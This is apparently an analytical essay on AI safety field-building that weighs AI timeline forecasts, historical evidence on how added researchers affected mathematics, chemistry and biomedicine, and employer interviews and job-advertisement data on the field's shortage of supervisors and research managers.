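The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

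The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

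Their main reason was a report from METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of an acceleration this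 large by November at less than 4%.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later, with a median of 2050 in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing AI forecasts. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to say clearly whether the prediction was right.

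The panel's demanding definition can't explain all of the gap, since Lifland and colleagues think AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. The panel also answered before METR's report, and its members may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These results are a reason to expect AGI before 2050, though they don't show that the AI Futures Project's date is right.

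None of these forecasts dates the critical period itself. It could end before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists if companies commit early to letting AI run their research. It could last for years afterwards if governments pause development or companies keep the ability to correct their systems. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, but whether to slow down is one of the decisive choices people in AI policy are trying to influence. If recruits help bring about a pause, they lengthen T, which the break-even model treats as fixed.

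The choice of date can still reverse the model's result. If the critical period ended in 2027, someone starting at the end of 2026 would not have time for a year of recruiting followed by a year of training. If the deadline were 23 years away, the same three recruits would add about 18 years of research.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a career calculator by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrates how a deadline limits what one person can contribute. It assumes graduation in 2029 and AGI around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years. Those count as only 1.7 years of average research because new researchers produce less. The student guesses that 30% of this work wouldn't otherwise be done, which reduces the contribution to about half a year. If the critical period ended in 2027, the student would still be at university. The student later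 admitted that the forecast cited for 2033 doesn't exist and that other inputs are probably wrong too, so the calculation is useful only as an illustration.

### Whether newcomers can still arrive in time

One reader of Bergal's essay, who expects AI to surpass top human experts at nearly everything by 2028, argued that field-builders should already give beginners less priority. The reader guessed that half the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. A recruit's useful time could therefore end before the critical period does, which is a separate problem from the training lag. In the example, if five years remain but AI overtakes the recruits after three, they add 0.3 years instead of 2.1.

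A commenter in the same discussion replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most field-building still looks good even on very short timelines. The commenter made a partial exception for high-school students, but someone else answered that they, too, sometimes take less than a year. These are impressions from people who have watched many careers, and the quickest successes are the easiest to remember. Cutting the lag from a year to six months also lowers the break-even point only from 3.8 years to 3.3, which is still too long for someone who expects the decisive choices in 2027.

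Others replied that most of a newcomer's value lies outside research, for example in explaining the risks to the public or helping governments coordinate. The sceptical reader conceded that the objection applies much less to policy and communications. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* argues that people with experience in government, journalism or operations can use it in AI safety, though they still have to learn the subject. An experienced civil servant might need a few months where a student needs years, and might also start with a higher q.

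The case for urgent recruitment relies on people like this. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027* (2026), warns that a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, and urges listeners to switch to AI safety now. This is compatible with the break-even model, because the model assumes a full year of recruiting and a single appeal takes far less time. Suppose a researcher with 18 months left spends one week persuading one person who can start useful work in six months. With the other inputs unchanged, the recruit adds about 0.09 years for 0.02 years of effort. This supports the advice of Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, that researchers should spend more of their time on field-building alongside their own work, but it doesn't support founding a programme whose first students would start a year from now.

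On the other hand, a programme that already exists when money arrives could expand quickly. Another reader of Bergal's essay expected donors at Anthropic to give much more to AI safety soon, and thought good people and projects to fund would then be scarcer than money. Programmes take time to set up, so waiting for the money would waste some of it. That is a reason to start early, but only if the critical period lasts long enough for people to spend the money well.

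In 2023 MATS, like Kidd's memo, treated short timelines as a reason to run more research in parallel. It added that longer timelines would favour careful research in sequence, because fast growth brings its own risks, and said it was expanding only as far as the supply of mentors and able scholars made prudent. The break-even model seems to imply the opposite, since it favours recruiting when more time is left. But MATS was considering how many people should work at once, while the model concerns whether new people can be ready before time runs out. Both considerations favour rapid recruiting when the deadline is too close for a slow sequence of projects but far enough away for recruits to finish training. Someone who joined in the summer of 2023 and needed a year to become useful would have about three and a half working years before the end of 2027, while someone who joins in January 2027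 with the same training lag would have none.

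## What happened when other sciences gained researchers

Growing fields often produce more, but this is weak evidence about the effect of adding people, because successful fields also attract people. The most useful evidence comes from cases where researchers joined a field for reasons unrelated to its success. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the Nazi dismissal of Jewish academics both led experienced scientists to move to the United States, and economists have studied what happened to the fields they joined.

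Newcomers can affect the people already in a field in two opposite ways. Crowding means a newcomer takes a post, a grant, a journal page or a reader's attention that someone else would have had. Knowledge spillover, which is unrelated to spillover into capabilities, means a newcomer's ideas make other researchers more productive. Both can happen at once, and most studies measure only their net effect.

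### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

In 1936 the Soviet authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. In response, his colleagues began to publish almost exclusively at home, in Russian. Over the following decades, Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, for every American paper on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet ones, but for every American paper on statistics there were only 0.06.

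After 1992 more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how far the earlier work of 29,392 American mathematicians overlapped with Soviet specialities, then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with a lot of overlap and those with little. Those with little overlap make a reasonable comparison group because they faced few Soviet competitors. They also had little use for Soviet ideas, since only 5% of the references in the ten most American fields went to work in Soviet-dominated fields.

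The émigrés were exceptionally good, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. They also knew things that nobody in the United States knew. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. Then a Soviet visitor introduced him to a body of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

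Even so, Americans who worked in Soviet specialities published less. Borjas and Doran's estimates imply that someone whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet mathematics lost 2.2 papers over 17 years compared with someone whose work was uncorrelated with it. They describe this as a loss of about a third for the average American, which seems too high, because hardly anyone's work overlapped perfectly. The correlation averaged only 0.09 among Americans who supervised doctoral students.

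Their comparison of whole groups is a better guide. They used careers up to 1991 to predict how many papers a year each group would publish from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
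| Soviet émigrés in the US | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The most exposed quarter published 21% less than predicted. The émigrés' papers made up for part of this, leaving the total about 2% below the prediction, within the margin of error. The prediction was also far off for the least exposed group, so the method is rough.

For 1992 to 2008 as a whole, Borjas and Doran used a different model and found 284 more papers a year than they would have expected without the influx. They conclude there is no evidence that the émigrés greatly enlarged American mathematics. However, the standard error is 166 papers, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 600 papers a year. The émigrés published about 430 papers a year in that period, which is within this range, so all of their papers could have been additional. The evidence for crowding is strong in the first decade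 and weaker afterwards.

Better papers did not make up for the lost ones. Among the most exposed Americans, the number of papers in the top tenth by citations fell by a little under a fifth. That number neither fell nor rose among those who wrote papers with an émigré, but they were not a random group.

Most of the harm fell on young mathematicians. A perfect overlap raised the chance of stopping publishing by about 50%, mainly among people with less than ten years' experience. Few of those who stopped started again, and the losses were at least as large 10 to 15 years later.

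The shortage of academic jobs explains much of this. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time mathematicians in American PhD-granting departments grew by only 2%, and it shrank in the 82 leading departments. The chair of Harvard's department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. Competition for journal space seems to have mattered too. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians shared more of their journals with the rest of the world, though ten countries are too few to be sure.

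The Soviet mathematicians needed no training, had high potential and brought complementary knowledge, which is more than most fellowships can promise of their recruits. Total output still barely changed, because the number of posts stayed nearly the same. AI safety should do better on that count because it has funders willing to pay for new posts. But it can't add experienced supervisors as quickly, and most of its recruits can't supervise anyone when they arrive. The émigrés could, and their doctoral students went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students.

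### German chemists and American patents

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. German and Austrian universities eventually dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of these continued their careers in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studied how American inventors responded to their arrival.

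Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of patents in which the émigrés were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were, to allow for the possibility that German chemists in general worked in promising areas. Excluding the émigrés' own patents, American inventors went from 149 patents per class per year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigrés' classes, and from 218 to 249 in the others. After controlling for factors such as the age of each class, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés' arrival raised American patenting by 31%, a figure they kept in the version published in 2014.

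Because the émigrés might have moved into areas that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues looked at the areas in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. The estimate rose to 71%. One explanation is that anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the best areas, so the simpler comparison understates their effect. The chemical firm Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

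Neither percentage is very certain. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each class's earlier trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant, although the effects for all years together still were. The whole increase also can't be credited to 26 people, because at least 34 younger German chemists moved to the United States too and worked in the same areas.

The growth came almost entirely from new people. Each year, an extra 58 American inventors per patent class entered the émigrés' fields, an increase of 35%, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already in those fields showed no clear increase in patenting. They became slightly less likely to patent with controls for career stage, and slightly more likely without them.

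The knowledge seems to have spread partly through collaboration. The 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré had 8 patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in the émigrés' fields. People who patented with those collaborators, but not with an émigré, also moved into these fields.

Waldinger, whose work Moser and colleagues summarise, found that the dismissals in Germany harmed the doctoral students left behind but had no significant effect on what the remaining professors published. Departments that lost people declined for a long time, mainly because they made worse appointments. This suggests that senior scientists contribute through training and hiring, which fits Ryan Kidd's view that research leads are the bottleneck.

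### Why mathematics crowded and chemistry grew

The usual explanation for the difference is that mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts and journal pages, while chemists faced no comparable limit. The US Patent Office doesn't cap the number of patents, and companies could hire chemists without waiting for a professor to retire. Moser and colleagues suggest that fixed resources such as journal space account for the mathematicians' losses.

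The two studies also counted different people, which makes their results look further apart than they are. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. They leave out anyone who entered mathematics later, whereas in chemistry the growth came from new entrants. The results are nearly the same for people who were already in each field, who on average did not gain from the newcomers.

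There is some evidence that mathematics had no overlooked boom among people who entered the field later. In 1991, 12% of new mathematics PhDs in the United States were unemployed, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause. The émigrés' own students did well, but only about 3% of students had a Soviet supervisor. Students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet specialities did worse than before, and Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the net effect on the average student was slightly negative.

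For AI safety, this means the published output of established researchers is a poor test of field-building, because it could stay flat while the field grows through new entrants. It also matters whether new people can enter areas where the number of jobs is growing. A programme that trains twenty people for the same three interpretability jobs resembles the mathematics case. If a few experienced cryptographers opened up a neglected area and other organisations then wanted to copy them, that would be closer to what happened with the chemists.

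The chemists' example is less encouraging if AI safety faces a deadline. Their collaborators began to patent much more only after 1940, seven years after the dismissals, and the overall effect peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. Patent processing explains part of the delay, since patents took an average of 3.3 years from application to issue. Even so, with a similar delay, the main benefit of recruiting people in 2026 would not arrive until well into the 2030s. AI safety researchers can publish online within days and learn from each other faster than chemists could in the 1930s, but recruiting and training new people would still take time.

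### What happens when the money stops growing

American biomedical research expanded to match a temporary surge in funding. The budget of its main public funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then Congress nearly froze it. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), the NIH was on track to spend 13.4% less on research in 2009 than five years earlier, presumably after adjusting for inflation.

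Universities had used the boom to hire many young researchers, often on salaries that depended on winning grants. When the growth ended, researchers who had built up laboratories became less likely to get their grants renewed and came under pressure to cut staff, while a glut of newly trained people competed for fewer jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, written when business and scientific groups wanted a similar increase for other sciences. They conclude that the surge and the slowdown "created substantial adjustment problems" and did nothing to fix long-standing problems with scientific careers.

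Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* adds that the doubling did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research. This is weaker evidence than the studies of émigrés, because there is no second NIH with a flat budget for comparison, and biomedical research might have produced less without the money. The harm to young researchers is easier to establish because it follows from arithmetic.

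The budget grew by about 14% a year. Suppose the number of posts grew at the same rate and 3% of post-holders retired each year. The field would then need to fill about 17% of its posts with new people each year. Once growth stops, it needs to fill only the 3% left by retirements, so openings fall by more than 80% even though nobody has lost a job. The people who started training during the boom still enter the job market several years later.

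A field can train more people than it can hire even while it is growing. Suppose AI safety posts grow by 30% a year and 5% of staff leave each year, which creates openings equal to 35% of posts. If growth slows to 10%, openings fall to 15%, and a training system built for the earlier rate produces more than twice as many people as the field can hire. Around 2,000 safety research fellows are expected in 2026, and many of them may already depend on rapid growth continuing to find jobs.

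AI safety faces this risk because a few philanthropists fund much of its independent work, and some potential donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies. If that value fell, donations could drop in the same year that companies cut their own safety staff. Issues in Science and Technology recommends raising research budgets gradually and steadily to avoid such swings.

A deadline weakens this advice. Someone who expects the decisive choices within four years may reasonably accept a glut of researchers in year six, provided the extra people do useful work before then. The glut would still hurt the recruits, and programmes should tell them so. A deadline also weakens Van Reenen and Freeman's case for giving more grants to young scientists. They argue that research builds skills that younger people will use for longer, but this matters much less if the important work ends before they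 reach mid-career.

### What outsiders bring after a leading scientist dies

Established researchers can also influence who enters a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. They defined the subfields with an algorithm that groups papers by subject rather than by who cited or worked with whom.

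After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the star's subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated this increase at 8.6% in a 2015 version of the paper. The newcomers drew on different literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Most of them came from other fields, and the star's existing rivals contributed little to the increase.

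Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Instead, the prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have deterred outsiders. Gatekeeping was more visible after a star died. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Entry also seems to have been lower where researchers formed a tight network or relied on a narrow set of techniques.

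A high citation count doesn't prove that the outsiders were right, since papers on a new topic can be cited because the topic is fashionable. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Like the life sciences, AI safety has many small groups, each built around one or two senior people. But it is much younger, and few of its leaders have had decades to dominate a subject.

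Still, the result bears on how programmes choose people. In a fellowship where mentors pick their own trainees, they can end up with people who share their assumptions, even without ill will. Kidd's advice to trainees not to defer to their mentors may help a little, but the scientists who brought new ideas in this study were qualified researchers from other fields who hadn't trained under the star. A programme that wants the same benefit could reserve some places for such people and have someone other than the existing mentors select them.

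This also complicates the case for research leads. Borjas and Doran report an earlier finding by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and another colleague that the co-authors of leading scientists became much less productive when those scientists died. A leading scientist can therefore make a group more productive while discouraging outsiders from working on its subject.

### More researchers and slower progress

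Each of these episodes covers one group of sciences for a limited time, but Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at long-run trends across the American economy and in particular cases such as computer chips, crops and medicine. They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. It had fallen sharply almost everywhere they looked, so it took more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

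The extra researchers were still useful. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips partly because they kept hiring, and progress might have slowed much earlier without the new staff. When output per researcher falls in any field, it is hard to tell whether the cause is crowding or a shortage of easy questions. Easy questions may run out more slowly in AI safety, because changes in AI systems keep creating new ones.

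*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) looked directly at field size, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that publish many papers a year, the most-cited papers tend to stay the same, and new papers have trouble getting attention unless they refer to well-known work. The few new papers that become highly cited don't do so by gradually gathering attention, according to the paper's abstract.

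Their explanation is that overwhelmed readers fall back on work they already know. A reader can compare several new ideas when a hundred papers appear, but when ten thousand appear, it is easier to relate each one to familiar work, and authors learn to present their papers that way.

A field's age could produce the same pattern. A young field explores many directions, then settles on a productive one and grows because of it. Its size and its fixed list of classics would both come from its success. Chu and Evans concede in their supplementary information that they can't rule this out. Their finding is therefore compatible with growth slowing a field down, but doesn't establish it.

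AI safety is also far smaller than most of these subjects, which average about 370,000 papers each. *Whose Safety?* counted 1,282 safety papers at major conferences in 2025. That many papers can still overwhelm readers, especially those who also follow forums and preprints, but nothing in the study of these larger subjects suggests that a few thousand people are enough to stop a field's ideas from changing.

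### How the disruption index works, and what is wrong with it

Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields rarely disrupt existing work. Such claims usually rest on the disruption index, which uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. For a given paper, one counts three groups of later papers:

- i, those that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list
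- j, those that cite both the paper and at least one work in its reference list
- k, those that cite works in its reference list but not the paper itself

The index is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, j is the number that cite both it and its sources, and k is the number that cite only its sources. It ranges from −1 to 1. If i is 6 and j and k are both 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that researchers no longer feel a need to cite the earlier work.

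The index is unreliable for a paper with no recorded references, because the second and third groups are then empty and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that this explains much of the well-known finding that science and technology have become less disruptive over the decades. It checked random samples of papers and patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that the original documents did contain references for 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents, but the database had lost them.

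Suppose, for example, that every paper's true score is 0, but the database has lost the references of 10 papers out of 100 in an early year and 2 out of 100 in a later one. The average score then falls from 0.10 to 0.02, an apparent drop of 80%, although only the record-keeping has changed. In the real data, removing the faulty records eliminates the decline for papers and reduces it for patents.

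*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding by citing other studies with similar results. Fang and Evans (2025) used a different index on two databases of roughly 20 million papers each and found that foundational work within fields has declined in recent years. Other researchers measured how closely products resemble one another instead of using reference lists, and found that earlier products were more disruptive among both 4,114 car models and 12,554 mobile devices.

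The evidence from products is less independent than it looks. A product near the start of a dataset has few recorded predecessors, so unless the researchers corrected for this, it could look original for the same reason as a paper without references. A company's first phone may also well be more novel than its tenth, regardless of the overall trend in innovation. The evidence from Fang and Evans is stronger because it comes from science and doesn't use the original index. But a decline over time wouldn't show that adding researchers caused it, and a funder deciding whether to support another fellowship needs to know the effect of the field's size.

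In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used the index to compare teams of different sizes. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive papers, patents and software, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Missing references affect this result only if databases omit them more often for small teams than for large ones. More fundamentally, teams choose their size to suit the problem, so splitting a large team in two wouldn't necessarily make its work more original.

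If the pattern holds in AI safety, it supports Kidd's preference for many small organisations, because a field can double its headcount without enlarging any team. But safety research shouldn't be judged by how disruptive it is. A paper that tests whether an existing safeguard works would usually get a low disruption score, since later papers would cite it alongside the work that introduced the safeguard. Yet a company could need that test before it releases a model.

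## What employers say they lack: interviews and job advertisements

Unlike the American universities that took in Soviet mathematicians, AI safety has funders who will pay for new posts, so something other than funding may limit how many people the field can absorb. Employers reach this limit whenever they turn down a good candidate or leave a post empty.

### What MATS heard in 2024 and 2025

MATS has interviewed the field's employers twice. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews, lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Kidd, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, explains that the field had grown too large for a few people to follow by intuition. The interviewers also wanted to check the claim, familiar from Kidd's 2023 memo, that a shortage of research leads is what holds the field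 back. They described three types of researcher:

- *Connectors* come up with new research directions and link theory to current experiments. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood is one of the examples.
- *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects or explaining the work. Most field-builders are Amplifiers, including the staff of MATS.

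In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at AI companies had long backlogs of experiments, and organisations with fewer than ten people usually had enough ideas from their founders. Few employers wanted another Connector unless that person had a strong record. As organisations approached about 20 people, they began to need Amplifiers to manage the other staff. So yams and colleagues thought the claim about research leads was only partly right. Mid-sized organisations did need more leadership, but they were often shorter of managers than of people with a vision.

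In the comments, one of the interviewers added that many employers had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The interviewer estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and, if the organisation can find them, deserves credit for about half of what they produce. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a first-hand employer's view, replying that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire.

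By late 2025, employers' main complaint had become a shortage of supervision. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, again mostly on the technical side. They told him that many talented juniors were arriving but organisations had too few senior people to develop them. Even when an organisation has money to hire more, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers. Employers therefore look for people who can work alone from the start. Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, they rely most on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. Fellowships help because they let a mentor watch someone work for months.

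Some large organisations, by contrast, had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount. AI companies also use their own engineers to fill many of the jobs that involve building safeguards into their products, because nobody can learn that work elsewhere.

The biggest change between the two studies is about automation. Employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more day-to-day experiments. Teams were already letting AI agents write whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work.

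This makes it risky to plan training around what employers want today. In 2024, MATS concluded that it should favour Iterators. Less than two years later, employers expected AI to do much of an Iterator's work, so someone who started a long training programme in 2024 might finish it just as demand fell. Junior posts are also where people learn to become senior, so cutting them could worsen the shortage of supervisors.

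Both studies report impressions, so they don't show how many organisations lack supervisors or how many posts are unfilled. Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, and interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs. MATS chose whom to interview, and it has an interest in the answer because it trains researchers and asks for donations to do so. But a shortage of supervisors is an awkward finding for MATS, because the researchers it trains need supervisors.

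The interviews also covered only existing organisations. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking these organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. People who might start new organisations could be valuable even if no current employer would hire them.

### What the advertisements count

Job advertisements provide counts, which the interviews lack. 80,000 Hours posted 3,654 openings in AI safety and security on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026, and tagged each with the main skills it called for. One post can have several tags.

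| Skill | All posts (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | – | 52% |

More than half of the posts don't have a research tag, yet most fellowships train researchers. The leadership category covers jobs with words such as "head", "director" or "chief" in the title, so it includes a head of finance but misses a research lead called a senior scientist. The leadership figures therefore don't show that research leads are unimportant.

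Advertisements also measure what employers ask for rather than what they can't find. A post that takes a week to fill counts as much as one that takes a year, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising. A few large employers also affect the totals. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 advertisements from public institutions.

The case for a shortage is stronger in AI security. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of publications on hiring and found very few programmes that train people in AI security, although nearly half of the jobs advertised at AI companies call for security skills. Zurek cautions that future demand is hard to predict because AI models are becoming much better at cybersecurity.

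Research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers also seem hard to find. An organisation that can't hire a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers. The candidates tend to be either committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also lists research managers, executives and mid-career staff. It notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher and could come from project management or executive coaching.

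These accounts agree partly because they share sources. Kidd helped produce both MATS studies, spoke to 80,000 Hours before it published its list and gave Zurek feedback. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. He may well be right, but the four accounts all draw on his knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, acknowledges this reliance on Kidd and MATS.

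### Too many applicants and not enough talent

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but quite a few still leave places unfilled. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, includes template letters that direct rejected applicants elsewhere.

Low acceptance rates overstate how many people are left out, because many people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, each with 30 places. Each programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but together they can take 300 people, or 30%.

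*There should be more AI safety orgs*, which Marius Hobbhahn wrote soon after founding Apollo Research, argued that the field was wasting good applicants. He thought the applicants in Apollo's hiring round at the time could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counts those who could do so within half a year if they had decent mentorship.

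That difference explains most of the apparent contradiction. Employers who say they lack talent usually mean people who need little supervision, while those who complain that the field wastes talent usually mean people who would do well with supervision. An organisation that advertises for a research lead and gets 300 applications might find 60 people who would make good juniors and two who could lead. It rejects the 60, and the post stays empty because the two accept offers elsewhere.

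Uncertainty about candidates makes employers more selective still. Suppose 20 out of 200 applicants would do well in a job, and 15 of them pass the interviews, along with 18 of the other 180. Someone picked at random from those who pass has a 45% chance of doing well. If references from trusted mentors cut the 18 to 5, the chance rises to 75%. An employer who would lose months of a senior researcher's time on a bad hire may reasonably leave the post empty at 45% but fill it at 75%.

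Employers told MATS they would like standard evaluations from mentors, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. Some wanted more than three months to judge whether a fellow could work alone. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. These changes would help employers find people who are already good enough but wouldn't create more supervisors.

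According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to the summer 2026 round and 804 reached the stage at which they could apply to particular mentors. Mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of applicants. MATS used a score to cut the pool to a size that mentors could review, so many of the people it dropped early may have been good enough. But mentors ranked only 1.5 people for every offer. If they ranked everyone they were willing to take, MATS could not have doubled its intake without lowering the mentors' standards, though it might have been able to if they stopped once they had enough names.

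### How many supervisors the field needs

If each mentor takes three fellows, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows need about 670 to 830 mentor places a year, more than the 600 technical staff in the 2025 count. Fellowships last a few months, so one mentor can fill two places a year, and 330 to 420 people would be enough. But three fellows per mentor may be optimistic. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, and at that ratio the field would need 1,700 to 2,100 mentor places a year.

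Programmes can make better use of their mentors' time by hiring research managers. At MATS, research managers guide and coordinate the scholars, which can free mentors to concentrate on the research. Programmes could also accept more mentors. In a comment under *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, Kidd reported that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. So more people are willing to mentor than the programme accepts, though the acceptance rate doesn't show whether those it turned down would mentor well.

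Jobs need more supervision than fellowships because they last longer. If 1,000 fellows took junior posts each year and each needed supervision for three years, the field would eventually have 3,000 juniors under supervision at a time. With each senior supervising three juniors, it would need 1,000 seniors.

The number of seniors can grow only as fast as juniors mature or experienced people arrive from outside. Suppose each senior trains three juniors over three years, and one in five of those juniors becomes a senior. Ten seniors then produce six more in three years, or about 17% growth a year. If 5% of seniors leave each year, growth falls to about 11%. Even without departures, the number of seniors grows more slowly than the field's headcount, which has grown by 25% to 40% a year. If juniors increase by 30% a year and seniors by 17%, the ratio of juniors to seniors rises from three to four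 in less than three years.

Several changes would speed this up by similar amounts:

| Change to the example | Annual growth in seniors |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Five juniors per senior instead of three | 26% |
| One junior in three becomes a senior instead of one in five | 26% |
| Training takes two years instead of three | 26% |
| Recruits from outside add 10% to the pool each year | 27% |

Giving each senior more juniors is the easiest change to make, but it can easily go wrong if each junior gets less attention. If that lowers the share who become seniors from 20% to 12%, the pool still grows by only 17% a year. Better selection or giving juniors their own projects to run could raise that share. Shortening training is harder, because people develop research taste partly by waiting to see which of their projects work out.

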